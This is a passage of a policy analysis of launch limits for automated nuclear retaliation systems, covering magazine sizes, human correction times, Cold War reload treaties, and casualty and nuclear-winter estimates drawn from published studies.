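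In his 2016 report, Scharre writes that an autonomous system's damage potential depends on how dangerous the weapon is, how long people take to correct a failure, how fast the system fires, how many weapons it carries, and how far it can reach. An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs has a much higher damage potential than a small drone with a pistol, even if both choose their own targets. He argues that militaries should also add up the damage potential of every system of the same type in operation, because identical systems can fail together.

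The firing rate and the correction time determine how many weapons the system would fire if it never ran out. The magazine and any reloads determine how many it has. The system can fire only the smaller of these two numbers, so multiplying all five factors together would overcount. Reach hardly limits an intercontinental missile, and a planner can account for the danger of each shot afterwards by counting warheads.

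### How many missiles a failure can release

Suppose *k* identical systems fail in the same way at the same moment. Each fires *r* missiles a minute from a magazine of *N* missiles. A reload takes a time *R* and adds *m* missiles, and people need a time *T* to stop the failure. (The letters start afresh here: *N* no longer means sites, and *m* no longer means warheads per missile.) The most missiles the systems can fire is

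*W* = *k* × min(*rT*, *N* + *m*⌊*T*/*R*⌋).

The half-brackets round down, so an unfinished reload does not count. The formula tends to overestimate because it counts reloading time from the moment the failure begins, while real crews would seldom start reloading before some tubes were empty.

A hypothetical system has 20 missiles, a few more than a Russian missile submarine carries. It fires one missile a minute, each missile has four warheads, and loading another 20 missiles takes three days.

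| Time to stop the failure | Missiles fired, one system | Warheads, one system | Warheads, three systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 | 40 | 120 |
| 1 hour | 20 | 80 | 240 |
| 1 day | 20 | 80 | 240 |
| 4 days | 40 | 160 | 480 |

If people act within ten minutes, half the magazine remains unfired. After twenty minutes the magazine is empty, and the total launched stays the same until the first reload is complete three days later. The reload time affects the total only if correction takes at least as long as reloading, so the first three rows would be the same whether reloading took two days or two years.

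The second premise is therefore true in those three rows, but the systems still release between 40 and 240 warheads. Doubling the reload time to six days would improve only the last row, where the total for one system would fall from 160 warheads to 80. If the designers instead cut the magazine from 20 missiles to three, one system could release no more than 12 warheads in any of the first three rows. However, it would release them within three minutes, so even a very alert crew would probably not stop any. With a small magazine, nearly all the protection comes from the peacetime decision to load only a few missiles.

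The last column depends on whether the three systems share a flaw. If only one fails, the other two add nothing. But a false warning sent to all three would have the same effect as a shared software fault, even if different companies had built the systems.

### How long correction takes

People can take a long time to understand a failing machine even when they are sitting in front of it. Scharre gives several examples. After an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, the crew and ground controllers needed 17 minutes to find the cause of the strange instrument readings, although the astronauts had heard the bang. At Three Mile Island, the operators took eight minutes to find a closed valve in the emergency cooling system and did not notice the stuck relief valve for more than two hours. The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, recognised within eleven seconds of the autopilot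 disconnecting that they had lost their airspeed readings, but they then misread how the aircraft was behaving and flew it into a stall.

All these times are far shorter than a reload that takes days, so they support the second premise. But several are longer than the ten minutes in the first row of the table. A launcher firing one missile a minute would have released 17 missiles in the time the Apollo crew took to understand what had happened.

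Physical access to the machine also matters. The automated weapons that navies and armies use against incoming missiles have crews on the same ship or base, who can physically disable them if they misfire. A remote supervisor has to work through software, which the original fault or an intruder may also have disabled. Scharre calls a weapon "fail-deadly" if it keeps attacking after it loses contact with its operators. An automatic retaliation system is fail-deadly by design, because it is meant to work after contact is lost. There may then be no correction time, because nobody can intervene.

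Relying on limited ammunition would be alarming if launchers could reload themselves. At present people have to reload them, and an attack that left nobody to stop the system would probably leave few people to do so. The harder case is when the crews at a base are alive but out of touch with their leaders. They find their launchers empty and conclude that a war has started. If they have standing orders to reload, they may well obey them, allowing the system to launch as many weapons again when they were supposed to correct its failure.

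American Patriot air defence batteries did something similar during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 24 March, a battery mistook a British Tornado aircraft for an anti-radar missile. The operator accepted the identification and authorised the shot, which killed the crew. As a precaution, commanders then kept the batteries on standby. On 2 April, one battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and its operator switched it to "ready" to prepare for an engagement. Because the battery was in automatic mode, this was in effect an order to fire, and its missile destroyed a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot. Scharre emphasises that people regained control each time and prevented a long run of such errors. This is fair, but nine days passed between the two incidents, longer than the reload in the example allows, and the standby order still did not prevent the second.

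Reloading a launcher while its automatic launch order is still in force would repeat the mistake of switching that battery to "ready". The crew would think they were restoring a reserve, but the missile would launch as soon as they connected it. A slow reload is a safeguard only if someone cancels the system's authority to fire before the crew loads the first new missile.

### Magazines in service today

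Magazines differ widely across Russia's forces. The figures below come from *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), an annual estimate by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group. The last column gives the number of missiles multiplied by the number of warheads listed for each.

| Launcher | Missiles ready to fire | Warheads listed per missile | Warheads in one magazine |
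|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine with Sineva missiles | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| Submarine with Bulava missiles | 16 | 6 | 96 |
| SS-18 silo | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Yars mobile launcher | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A hidden submarine is the best place for a launch quota, but it also carries the most missiles ready to launch. A navy could physically enforce a quota of three missiles only by sending a Bulava submarine to sea with 13 of its 16 tubes empty. The submarine could not reload until it returned to port. But missile submarines are expensive to build and crew, so admirals would presumably want to fill the other tubes and rely on software to enforce the quota.

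A silo has the smallest possible magazine, a single missile, but governments build silos in large numbers. Russia has 40 launchers for the SS-18, so *N* is one and *k* is 40 in the formula, and a fault that fired them all would release up to 400 warheads. Dividing the same missiles among more launchers does not reduce the total fired if one order launches them all. It can also leave less time to correct a fault, because 40 silos can fire at about the same time, while a submarine has to fire its missiles one after another. A correction would have to come within a minute or two to stop any of the silo launches.

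Russia's Sirena-M is the clearest case of a system whose own ammunition is a misleading guide to how many weapons it could launch. Kristensen and colleagues list three launchers for it and no warheads. Its missiles, like Perimeter's command rockets, are a back-up means of sending launch codes to Russia's intercontinental missiles. They estimate that the land-based missiles that could receive such codes have 324 launchers and 1,092 assigned warheads.

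Mobile launchers also hold one missile each, but they are easier to reload. A truck can drive to a spare missile or meet one on the road, whereas a silo's new missile has to be delivered to it, and the silo may need repairs. According to *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict*, an American intelligence estimate from the mid-1980s, mobile missiles would make it easier for the Soviet Union to fire its reserve missiles in a second round.

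Bombers can carry many weapons. The 1979 SALT II treaty allowed an average of 28 long-range cruise missiles on each bomber equipped for them. But a bomber takes hours to reach a distant target, which gives people time to correct a mistake, and its crew can turn back at any point before releasing a weapon. The aircraft must also land before anyone can rearm it. The chance to correct a mistake during the flight depends on having a crew, or at least a working radio link. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) discusses nuclear-armed drones that could stay in the air for long periods, which a government might want to use to signal resolve or to strike. It warns that intruders could hack uncrewed nuclear platforms, or that operators could lose control of them.

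### Poseidon and the magazine of one

Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia has developed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. It is both the platform and the ammunition, so detonating the warhead destroys the torpedo. Each torpedo can therefore cause only one nuclear explosion and cannot be reloaded. This seems to be as firm as a limit set by ammunition can be.

The closest comparison in Scharre's report is the Harpy, a small conventional weapon that can spend more than two and a half hours searching for enemy radars and dives into the first one it finds. If its software mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones, a Harpy can hit only one of them, while a drone with the same software and several missiles could hit several. Operators also decide on each Harpy launch separately, so they can hold back the rest after the first mistake, though they may not be able to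 recall those already in the air.

Like the Harpy, each Poseidon carries one warhead, so it can cause only one explosion. But a mistaken launch would be harder to correct. Poseidon would travel much further than the Harpy, and radio links work badly under water, so a government that sent one out by mistake might have no way to call it back. The limit of one explosion therefore depends almost entirely on the single warhead. If a submarine released six Poseidons on the same false order, there could be six explosions.

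A human decision to release a Poseidon would also not determine what the torpedo does afterwards. Horowitz and colleagues discuss nuclear torpedoes that could evade defences or choose targets on their own, and suggest that states might want them because they would make a second strike more certain. If a torpedo could choose its own target, a person would decide to cause one nuclear explosion, but the machine would select the location. A launch limit of one would not restrict that selection.

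### Soviet reloading and the treaties against it

American governments worried about reloading for decades, mainly because they feared losing a long war. In a 1960s intelligence estimate published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, analysts saw much evidence that the Soviet Union meant to give its medium- and intermediate-range missile sites a substantial ability to fire again. "Cold-launched" missiles in the next generation made this easier. Gas pressure pushes them out of the silo before the engine lights, so the exhaust does not burn the silo and crews can reuse it sooner.

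Three promises in SALT II were meant to deal with the problem. According to the American Presidency Project's text, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, each side agreed not to supply its launch areas with more intercontinental missiles than normal use required, not to store extra ones at launch sites, and not to develop, test or deploy "systems for rapid reload". An agreed statement defined normal deployment as one missile at each launcher. In the formula, the first two promises keep *m* small by removing spare missiles, and the third keeps *R* long.

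The rules covered land-based intercontinental missiles but not the reloading of submarines, and they allowed spare missiles for maintenance, training and replacement. They did not define "rapid". The informal American view was that it meant anything under 24 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* (1980). The treaty never came into force. President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979, but in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

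The same magazine article contains the best public account of a Soviet reload exercise. Robin Beard, a Republican congressman, said that Soviet crews had practised reloading between 25 and 40 SS-18 silos over five days and had moved real equipment from place to place. The details should be treated with caution, because he released them a month before a presidential election to embarrass the administration that had negotiated SALT II, and he presented part of the account only as what he understood to be true. But the basic claim is plausible, since American intelligence still took Soviet reloading seriously several years later.

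If Beard's figures are right, the crews reloaded five to eight silos a day. One team working round the clock would have taken three to five hours per silo, and several teams working at once would have taken longer on each. This fits testimony to a House of Representatives panel in 1978 that reloading a cold-launched missile's silo would take "only a matter of hours". Beard also argued that a country able to reload 40 silos could reload all 326 of its SS-18 silos. At the pace of the exercise, that would have taken six to nine weeks and required 326 spare missiles.

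These numbers are reassuring because reloading would have added little to an accidental launch. Suppose a fault had fired all 326 missiles and gone uncorrected for a whole day while crews kept reloading and the system kept firing. The first salvo would have carried up to 3,260 warheads. The reload capability that most alarmed American officials would have added five to eight missiles with up to 80 warheads, or about 2 per cent.

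Under a small stock limit, such as three missiles, the same five to eight reloads in a day would let an automatic system launch several times its limit. A government that relies on such a limit therefore has more reason than the Cold War powers had to keep spare missiles far from its launchers. START I, the 1991 treaty between Washington and Moscow, offers a model. Under the text reproduced by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor, a missile removed from a submarine's launcher may be only at a site approved for such missiles or on its way to one.

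Spare missiles are also hard for outsiders to count. SALT II limited launchers, which satellites can see, and did not count stored missiles. Jake Garn, a Republican senator, complained in 1980 that "we have no idea how many missiles the Soviets have". If a government announced a stock limit of three missiles, its enemies would also doubt it unless they were allowed to inspect its storage sites.

### Warheads kept apart from missiles

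A government can go further and keep the warheads themselves in storage. The magazine is then effectively empty, and *R* becomes the time crews need to fetch and fit a warhead. If people discover the fault before then, no nuclear weapon is launched. This is the strongest form of stock limit, but it is useless for automatic retaliation because the system would have no nuclear weapon ready to fire when the attack came.

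The practical version is a mixed force, in which crews fit warheads to, say, three missiles and the remaining warheads stay in a depot under separate guard. If each of the three missiles carries four warheads, the limit is 12 warheads, and no software fault can raise it. The weakness is that leaders can order crews to fit the stored warheads in a crisis, and North Korea would probably do so early. That order raises *N*, the one number in the formula that decides the outcome.

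The delay also depends on distance, since a depot next to the launchers adds less than one a day's drive away. Russia has deployed shorter-range nuclear weapons to its ally Belarus, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Kristensen and colleagues report that a nuclear weapons storage site there appears to be nearing completion. Warheads at such a site could be kept separate from their missiles but close enough for crews to join them quickly.

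Separation also depends on people keeping track of which weapons are where. Scharre describes how, in 2007, an American B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear weapons aboard, without the pilots or crew knowing. The six weapons, equal to half the stock in the mixed force above, stayed unsecured on the parked aircraft until someone discovered them the next day. As far as is known, no one came close to launching them, but the incident undermines the idea that keeping weapons in a depot reliably limits how many can be launched.

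### Loading since New START expired

New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 missiles and bombers in total, including those not deployed. Russian officials said they would keep to the central limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service.

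Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reports that each country now has around 1,770 deployed warheads. One reason this exceeds the treaty limit of 1,550 is that the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. The 2025 estimate for Russia was 1,718, but such estimates are too imprecise for an increase this small to show that Russia has begun loading more warheads.

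"Deployed" also covers weapons that nobody has loaded. The American total in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) includes about 100 tactical bombs at bases in Europe, which crews would have to load onto aircraft before anyone could use them. An estimate of what a faulty system could fire within an hour should leave them out.

Russia could load more warheads onto its missiles. The 2026 estimate assigns a total of 2,020 warheads to Russian land- and submarine-based missiles, which is more than Russia has deployed on all its forces, including bombers, so some missiles must carry fewer warheads than the estimate lists for them. Before the treaty ended, analysts at the Federation of American Scientists thought that Russia could in theory raise its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent. Arming the bombers would take hours or days. Loading the submarines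 fully could take months, and changing the warheads on the land-based missiles could take several years.

This affects how many warheads a launch limit allows, but not correction time, because none of it could happen during an accident. A limit of six missiles allows 24 warheads when each missile carries four, and 36 if technicians later load six on each, with no change to the software or the launchers. While New START was in force, the treaty's ceiling on warheads restrained such growth. Now the launch limit itself has to be a number of warheads, and someone has to check it again whenever technicians open a missile's nose cone.

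### Who controls the reload

People carry out every stage of a reload today. Someone releases the missile from storage, drivers bring it to the launcher, a crane crew lowers it in, technicians connect it and fit the warheads, and someone enters the targets. Any of them might ask why the last missile was launched. These people protect the limit best if they take orders from a chain of command that the automatic system cannot imitate. If the system can send the depot a valid request for more missiles, the crews no longer act as an independent check on it, just as the first Patriot operator did not when he approved the Patriot system's mistake.

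Governments might also automate reloading. Diplomats already considered this possible in 1972, when the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, banned "automatic or semi-automatic" systems for rapidly reloading interceptor launchers. An intercontinental missile is much heavier than most interceptors, so a machine to load one would be large and conspicuous. It would be easier to automate reloading for smaller missiles carried on trucks.

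Horowitz and colleagues point out that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. Such a regime would also have a reason to automate reloading, which takes more people than launching does.

Automatic reloading would raise the limit greatly. If a machine could refill all the tubes of the 20-missile system in thirty minutes, the first magazine would be empty after twenty minutes and the second ready after fifty. Ten more missiles would leave by the end of the hour, for a total of 30 instead of 20. The formula permits up to 60 because it allows for a machine that refills some tubes while others are still firing. Left alone for a day, the system would fire every missile the loading machine could reach without a person's help, and that number would be its launch limit.

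Such a machine would also work better after a false alarm than after a real attack. Horowitz and colleagues note that rule-based automation can be very reliable in predictable settings but often performs poorly in new ones. After a real attack, there would be broken roads, debris and power cuts, and a loading machine would quite possibly jam. After a false alarm, the site would be undamaged and everything would be where the programmers had expected.

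## How much damage a few nuclear weapons can do

The third premise of the case for a launch limit is that a small launch would do tolerable damage. But even three missiles with four warheads each would cause 12 explosions. A country of 100 million people would survive the loss of a city, but it is hard to imagine its government accepting that risk for the sake of another country's command system.

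### One weapon on a large city

Most estimates of deaths start from Hiroshima. The bomb dropped there had a yield of 15 kilotons, equal to the energy of 15,000 tons of TNT. About twenty minutes after the explosion, separate fires merged into one, which burned nearly everything combustible within 2 kilometres. Roughly half the people in that area died.

Many modern warheads are far more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, so analysts have to extrapolate. Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel (1986), in *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout*, describe the method that they believed virtually all government calculations used. It assumes that people exposed to a given overpressure (the rise in air pressure at the front of the blast wave) die at the same rate as they did at Hiroshima. The distance at which a weapon produces a given overpressure grows with the cube root of its yield.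 A one-megaton weapon is 67 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, so it produces the same overpressure about four times as far away, at 8 kilometres instead of 2.

Postol (1986), in *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas*, argued that this method misses what a very large fire does. A megaton explosion would ignite so wide an area at once that people who survived the blast could not get out before the heat, the gases and the gale-force winds killed them. Daugherty and his co-authors turned this idea into a "conflagration model". Everyone dies except in the outermost 2 kilometres of the fire, where half die, as at Hiroshima. If the fire has a radius of *R* kilometres and the city has *ρ* people per square kilometre, the number killed inside the fire is

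*D* = ½π*ρ*[(*R* − 2)² + *R*²].

The estimates for one megaton use radii from 8 to 15 kilometres, because the spread of the fire depends on the buildings and the clarity of the air. The table compares the two methods for an imaginary city with 5,000 people per square kilometre.

| Yield | Method | Radius of fire | Deaths inside the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 kilotons | Hiroshima death rate | 2 km | 31,000 |
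| 100 kilotons | Hiroshima rate, scaled by overpressure | 3.8 km | 110,000 |
| 1 megaton | Hiroshima rate, scaled by overpressure | 8 km | 500,000 |
| 1 megaton | Conflagration, smallest fire | 8 km | 790,000 |
| 1 megaton | Conflagration, medium fire | 12 km | 1.9 million |
| 1 megaton | Conflagration, largest fire | 15 km | 3.1 million |

A city twice as crowded would lose twice as many people. Hiroshima itself lost far more than 31,000, because its centre was much more crowded than the imaginary city. The last four rows describe the same weapon and city, yet the estimates differ by a factor of six. With real census data, Daugherty and colleagues found that the methods differed by a smaller factor, 1.5 to 4.1, probably in part because real cities are less crowded towards their edges.

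Officials may be using estimates from the low end of this range. According to *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use*, traditional military assessments leave out fire and atmospheric contamination. A president who asked how much damage a three-warhead limit would still allow might be given a figure for blast alone.

*The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, examined single explosions over Detroit and Leningrad, assuming the rest of the country was intact. This assumption is unrealistic for a war between superpowers but fits an accidental launch of one warhead. Help could come from outside the city, and most of the country's hospitals and food supplies would still be available.

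The same weapon might kill hardly anyone if it exploded elsewhere. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) sets out four war scenarios for researchers to model, and the smallest is a single 20-kiloton warhead that a government detonates outside any urban area to "demonstrate resolve". A missile silo is a deadlier target than an empty area. To destroy one, an attacker has to detonate the weapon close to the ground, where the fireball sucks up soil and mixes it with radioactive debris. Much of this mixture falls within a day in a long strip downwind. Daugherty and his co-authors estimated that an attack on American silos and their launch centres with 2,232 warheads of 500 kilotons each would kill 4.9 million people, or about 2,200 per warhead, given typical February winds and fairly optimistic assumptions about radiation. The average is only a rough guide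 to a single explosion, since fallout from neighbouring silos overlaps, but it is far below the death toll in every row of the table.

A weapon exploded hundreds of kilometres up could also do damage on the ground, because it produces an electromagnetic pulse that can burn out electronics and drive strong currents through long power lines over a very wide area. Experts disagree about how much of a power grid would fail and for how long. A commission set up by the US Congress warned in the 2000s of a long national collapse, whereas the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, concluded in 2019 that regional blackouts were more likely and that few large transformers would be lost. If the commission was right, a system limited to launching one warhead could still cause a national disaster, so its designer would have to restrict the height of the explosion as well as the number of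 weapons.

### Ten weapons

Ten 100-kiloton warheads on ten cities like the imaginary one would kill about 1.1 million people. Ten one-megaton warheads that started medium-sized fires would kill about 19 million, if the target country had ten cities that large.

Real cities can be much more crowded. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* (2022) describes a study led by Rutgers climate scientist Lili Xia that includes direct deaths in hypothetical wars between India and Pakistan. In one war, 250 weapons of 100 kilotons kill 127 million people, or about 510,000 per weapon. At that rate, ten would kill about 5 million. The toll would probably be higher, because planners trying to kill as many people as possible would start with the most crowded targets.

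At this scale, the choice of targets matters more than any other. Ten warheads on remote silos might kill some 22,000 people, if each killed as many as the average warhead in the large silo attack. But a government that can fire only ten weapons has little reason to aim at silos, because it could not destroy enough of them to matter. It could make a stronger threat by aiming at cities, as advocates of minimum deterrence propose. A low launch limit therefore gives planners a reason to choose the targets where each weapon kills the most people.

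A large country could continue to exist as a state after ten nuclear explosions, though it might take decades to recover. In a small country, ten weapons could destroy every major city.

### A hundred weapons on cities, factories or bases

Daugherty and colleagues at Princeton University provide the clearest test of how much the choice of targets changes the result. Using the 1980 census, they calculated the effects of about 100 one-megaton explosions on the United States at night for three separate sets of targets: the centres of the 100 largest urban areas; 101 factories important to the military; and 99 bomber bases, naval bases, weapon stores, and command and warning sites.

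The worst result was 56 million deaths. Aiming at factories instead of city centres did not reduce the number much, because most of the factories were in urban areas such as Boston, Detroit and Los Angeles. Even the attack on nuclear bases and command sites could kill more than 10 million people, because some bombers and their refuelling aircraft were based just outside Chicago and Sacramento, and the command posts included the White House and the Pentagon. Restricting an automated system to military targets would therefore protect civilians only if someone also checked what was next to each target.

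In the smallest war Xia models, 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each kill 27 million people in India and Pakistan. Together these weapons have less than a sixtieth of the explosive power in the Princeton attacks, yet they kill about half as many people as the worst of those attacks. Halving the yield of the warheads subject to a launch limit would therefore improve safety less than it appears to.

Official estimates of deaths from "limited" attacks have been unreliable. In March 1974, the US defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told a Senate subcommittee that he had in mind casualties of 15,000 to 25,000. By September, his department expected about a million deaths from an attack on missile silos and half a million from one on bomber bases. Jerome Wiesner, who had written the 1962 memo on weapon locks, then chaired a panel that questioned the assumptions behind these figures, including that people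 in cities would find shelters with supplies for thirty days. In July 1975, the department estimated 3.2 to 16.3 million deaths from more comprehensive attacks. The Princeton group estimated 13 to 34 million deaths from a major attack with almost 3,000 warheads.

The later attacks were larger, which accounts for part of the rise, but much of it came from more realistic assumptions about shelter, fallout and fire. Scientific American's *Civilian Casualties from Counterforce Attacks* describes the 1975 discussion as the only known public one by the Department of Defense. A government that wanted to automate retaliation would have the same incentive to choose assumptions that kept the casualty estimate low.

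### From burning cities to failed harvests

If a hundred or more nuclear weapons were used on cities, the smoke might kill more people than the explosions. Soot from the burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, and cause global cooling and crop loss, known as nuclear winter.

The heat of an explosion starts fires kilometres away, and the blast starts more by breaking gas lines and short-circuiting wiring. Where there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, which drives a column of hot smoke upwards. The smoke contains soot, which rain soon washes out of the lower atmosphere, but there is little rain above about 12 kilometres. Soot that reaches that height absorbs sunlight, warms and rises further, and it can stay up for years while winds spread it around the world. Less sunlight reaches the ground, temperatures and rainfall drop,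 and crops fail in countries that had no part in the war.

Xia's team modelled the later steps for six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 teragrams (million tonnes). They used a climate model to calculate how the soot would change temperature, rainfall and sunlight, then fed the results into models of crops and fisheries. Average temperatures over the world's farmland fell by up to 1.5 °C with 5 teragrams of soot and by up to 14.8 °C with 150. The cooling was worst in the first two years and lasted more than ten. Even with 5 teragrams, the main crops yielded 7 per cent fewer calories over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since international records began in 1961.

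| Weapons on cities | Soot (teragrams) | Killed directly | Change in world food calories, year 2 | Without food by the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | +14% | 255 million |
| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | −6% | 926 million |
| 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | −17% | 1.4 billion |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | −28% | 2.1 billion |
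| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | −37% | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | −77% | 5.3 billion |

The last two columns assume that people eat half the grain that farmers now feed to animals. The first row therefore shows more food than before the war, because grain feeds more people directly than it does as meat. Yet 255 million people still go without food, because the model also assumes that all international trade in food stops. Xia's team calculated that if trade stopped without any war, countries could feed only 94.8 per cent of their people from their own production, which would leave about 350 million without enough food. So the famine in the smallest war comes mainly from the assumption about trade. If countries shared food evenly after that war, there would be enough for everyone. By the second row the climate clearly matters, and in the last row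 there would be too little food however countries shared it.

The model leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, contamination, and damage to crops from ultraviolet light, all of which would make the harm worse. It also leaves out most of the ways farmers might adapt, such as switching to hardier crops, which could reduce the harm.

For a launch limit, the figures per weapon are more useful than the totals. Each weapon in these wars puts between 0.05 and 0.15 teragrams of soot into the stratosphere, except in the largest war, where the figure is lower. Ten weapons would therefore put up between 0.5 and 1.5 teragrams. This is well below the smallest amount that Xia's team modelled, and any effect on harvests would probably be small. Ten weapons would still put up at least 25 times as much soot as the great Canadian and Australian wildfires of recent years. Smoke from those fires rose further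 as the sun heated it and circled the world for months, which is good evidence for that step of the theory, though at a much smaller scale.

### How high the soot rises

The main scientific challenge comes from a Los Alamos National Laboratory study, *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner and colleagues, 2018). It modelled a war in which India and Pakistan explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons each, the number and yield in the first row of the table. In a simulation with 5 teragrams of soot placed at an altitude of 9 to 13 kilometres, the climate responded much as earlier studies had predicted, so the two sides agree fairly well on what soot does once it is high enough.

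The studies disagree about how the soot gets high into the atmosphere. The Los Alamos team also simulated the fireballs and fires, in more detail than earlier groups had. The fires made about 3.7 teragrams of soot, not far short of 5, but the vast majority stayed below 12 kilometres, where weather would remove it. The cooling was much weaker than in earlier studies, significant effects on global temperature ended within five years, and none of the team's simulations produced a nuclear winter.

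Alan Robock, a co-author of Xia's study, and others objected that the simulated cities contained too little fuel, the wind was too strong for a firestorm, and the simulation was too short. They also objected that it left out latent heat, the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud, which makes thunderclouds grow so tall. In their 2019 *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team ran the model with more fuel, argued that their wind was weak enough for a firestorm, and defended the short simulation because the soot most likely to rise high is released early. They accepted that their fire had not become a firestorm, but said that one was unlikely in dense Indian and Pakistani city centres, where most buildings are concrete. They agreed that latent heat needed more research.

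That concession now looks important because, in 2022, Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps found that firestorm plumes need latent heat to reach the stratosphere. They concluded that researchers should not use dry simulations to study how high such plumes rise. This weakens the Los Alamos result for cities that produce firestorms, but not the argument that concrete cities may not produce them. In *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a contributor points out that not every nuclear explosion starts a firestorm, giving Nagasaki as an example. The contributor also thinks that about 100 firestorms might be enough for a serious nuclear winter.

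Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, reached conclusions between those of the two camps in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). They simulated individual smoke plumes from the same hundred weapons with a weather model, then fed the soot into a global model. ZME Science reported that simulated fires in dense urban areas cooled the world by 1 to 1.5 °C, while fires in suburbs had little or no effect. These results suggest that the climate effect of a launch depends at least as much on what burns as on the number of warheads.

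Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that scientists are split according to who employs them. University researchers have mostly found severe effects, while weapons laboratories, which benefit from a strong nuclear posture, have stressed the doubts. This account has some historical truth, but the Livermore result does not fit it well, and we cannot work out from a scientist's employer whether smoke rises above 12 kilometres.

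A National Academies committee did not resolve this disagreement. It ran no models of its own, left out radioactive fallout, and concluded that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the choice of targets to the famine. It judged this uncertainty to be especially large for fires and their smoke, and for how societies would respond. It recommended that several groups run their models on the same inputs and compare the results. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

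Newer work has identified other harms but has not settled how high the soot rises. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses existing simulations with 5 and 150 teragrams of soot. Smoke in the stratosphere damages the ozone layer, so more ultraviolet light reaches the ground once the smoke clears. The paper estimates that this would cause thousands of additional deaths even after a regional war. However, the 5 teragrams are an assumed input, so anyone who accepts the Los Alamos result would expect fewer deaths.

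### Several hundred weapons

Several hundred weapons is hardly a small number, but an automated system could launch that many if its limit failed. In Xia's scenarios, a war with 500 weapons of 100 kilotons each kills 164 million people directly, and one with 250 kills 127 million. Halving the number of weapons reduces direct deaths by less than a quarter, because the first 250 already hit the most crowded places. A limit therefore has to be very low to greatly reduce the number of deaths.

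The number of weapons that hit cities also matters more than the total. In the National Academies' scenario for a regional war, 150 warheads explode, but only 20 of them in or next to urban areas. At the rates of soot production Xia gives for weapons of that size, those 20 would send up 1 to 1.3 teragrams of soot, about a quarter of the amount from her smallest war, in which all 100 weapons hit cities. In the scenario with 400 warheads, 180 explode in or near urban areas. They would send up at least 17 to 27 teragrams, since most of them are more powerful than any in Xia's table. If her team is right about the soot, about a billion people or more could go without food.

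The committee assumed that an attacker would aim most weapons at military targets outside cities, to stop the other side from firing back. That assumption may be reasonable for a large arsenal under human command, but it fits poorly with an automated system that has only a few weapons and exists only to retaliate.

### Numbers that people have proposed as safe

Two proposals set a limit on how many nuclear weapons the world or a country could safely have. In 2018, Joshua Pearce and David Denkenberger proposed a limit of 100 per country. They estimated how many weapons a country could use before the effects on the climate did unacceptable damage to its own society, optimistically assuming that nobody fired back. They concluded that using more than 100 would be against the interests of even a well-placed attacker. Their limit is based on the safety of the attacker's citizens and doesn't account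 for the people killed in the attack.

Seth Baum had proposed a lower limit in 2015, of about 50 weapons for the whole world. He called it "winter-safe deterrence", meaning a force that can deter attacks without risking a catastrophic nuclear winter. That limit would protect people everywhere from the climate effects. The limit of 100 weapons per country would allow the nine nuclear-armed countries 900 in total, about 18 times Baum's figure.

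Both limits depend on disputed climate research. If the Los Alamos team is right, the climate threshold is higher than either proposal assumes, but the direct deaths would be the same. Even a limit low enough to prevent a global famine could allow millions of direct deaths. At the average number of deaths per weapon in Xia's smallest war, fifty 15-kiloton weapons would kill about 13 million people. Fifty 100-kiloton weapons would kill about 25 million.

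The climate effects might also be tolerable for some countries but not for others. In Xia's simulated war between India and Pakistan with 250 small weapons, food production hardly changes in India and rises by about a fifth in Pakistan, leaving aside the destruction of the war itself. Russia loses more than half its food and North Korea nearly nine-tenths, although neither takes part. The worst famine would fall on countries other than those that decided to rely on such weapons.

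Twelve warheads are far below all these thresholds. On any of the models, 12 explosions would be very unlikely to cause a famine, while an unlimited launch by Russia or the United States might. This gain in safety is the best argument for a launch limit.

Limiting the damage may not make it acceptable. Suppose the system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of a mistaken launch in which 12 warheads of 100 kilotons hit cities like the imaginary one. The warheads would kill 1.3 million people, an average of 1,300 deaths a year. That average is hard to compare with other risks that governments accept, because all 1.3 million people would die in one day, most of them in a country that never agreed to the arrangement. Normal accident theory also suggests that nobody can know whether the true chance is one in 1,000 or one in 50.

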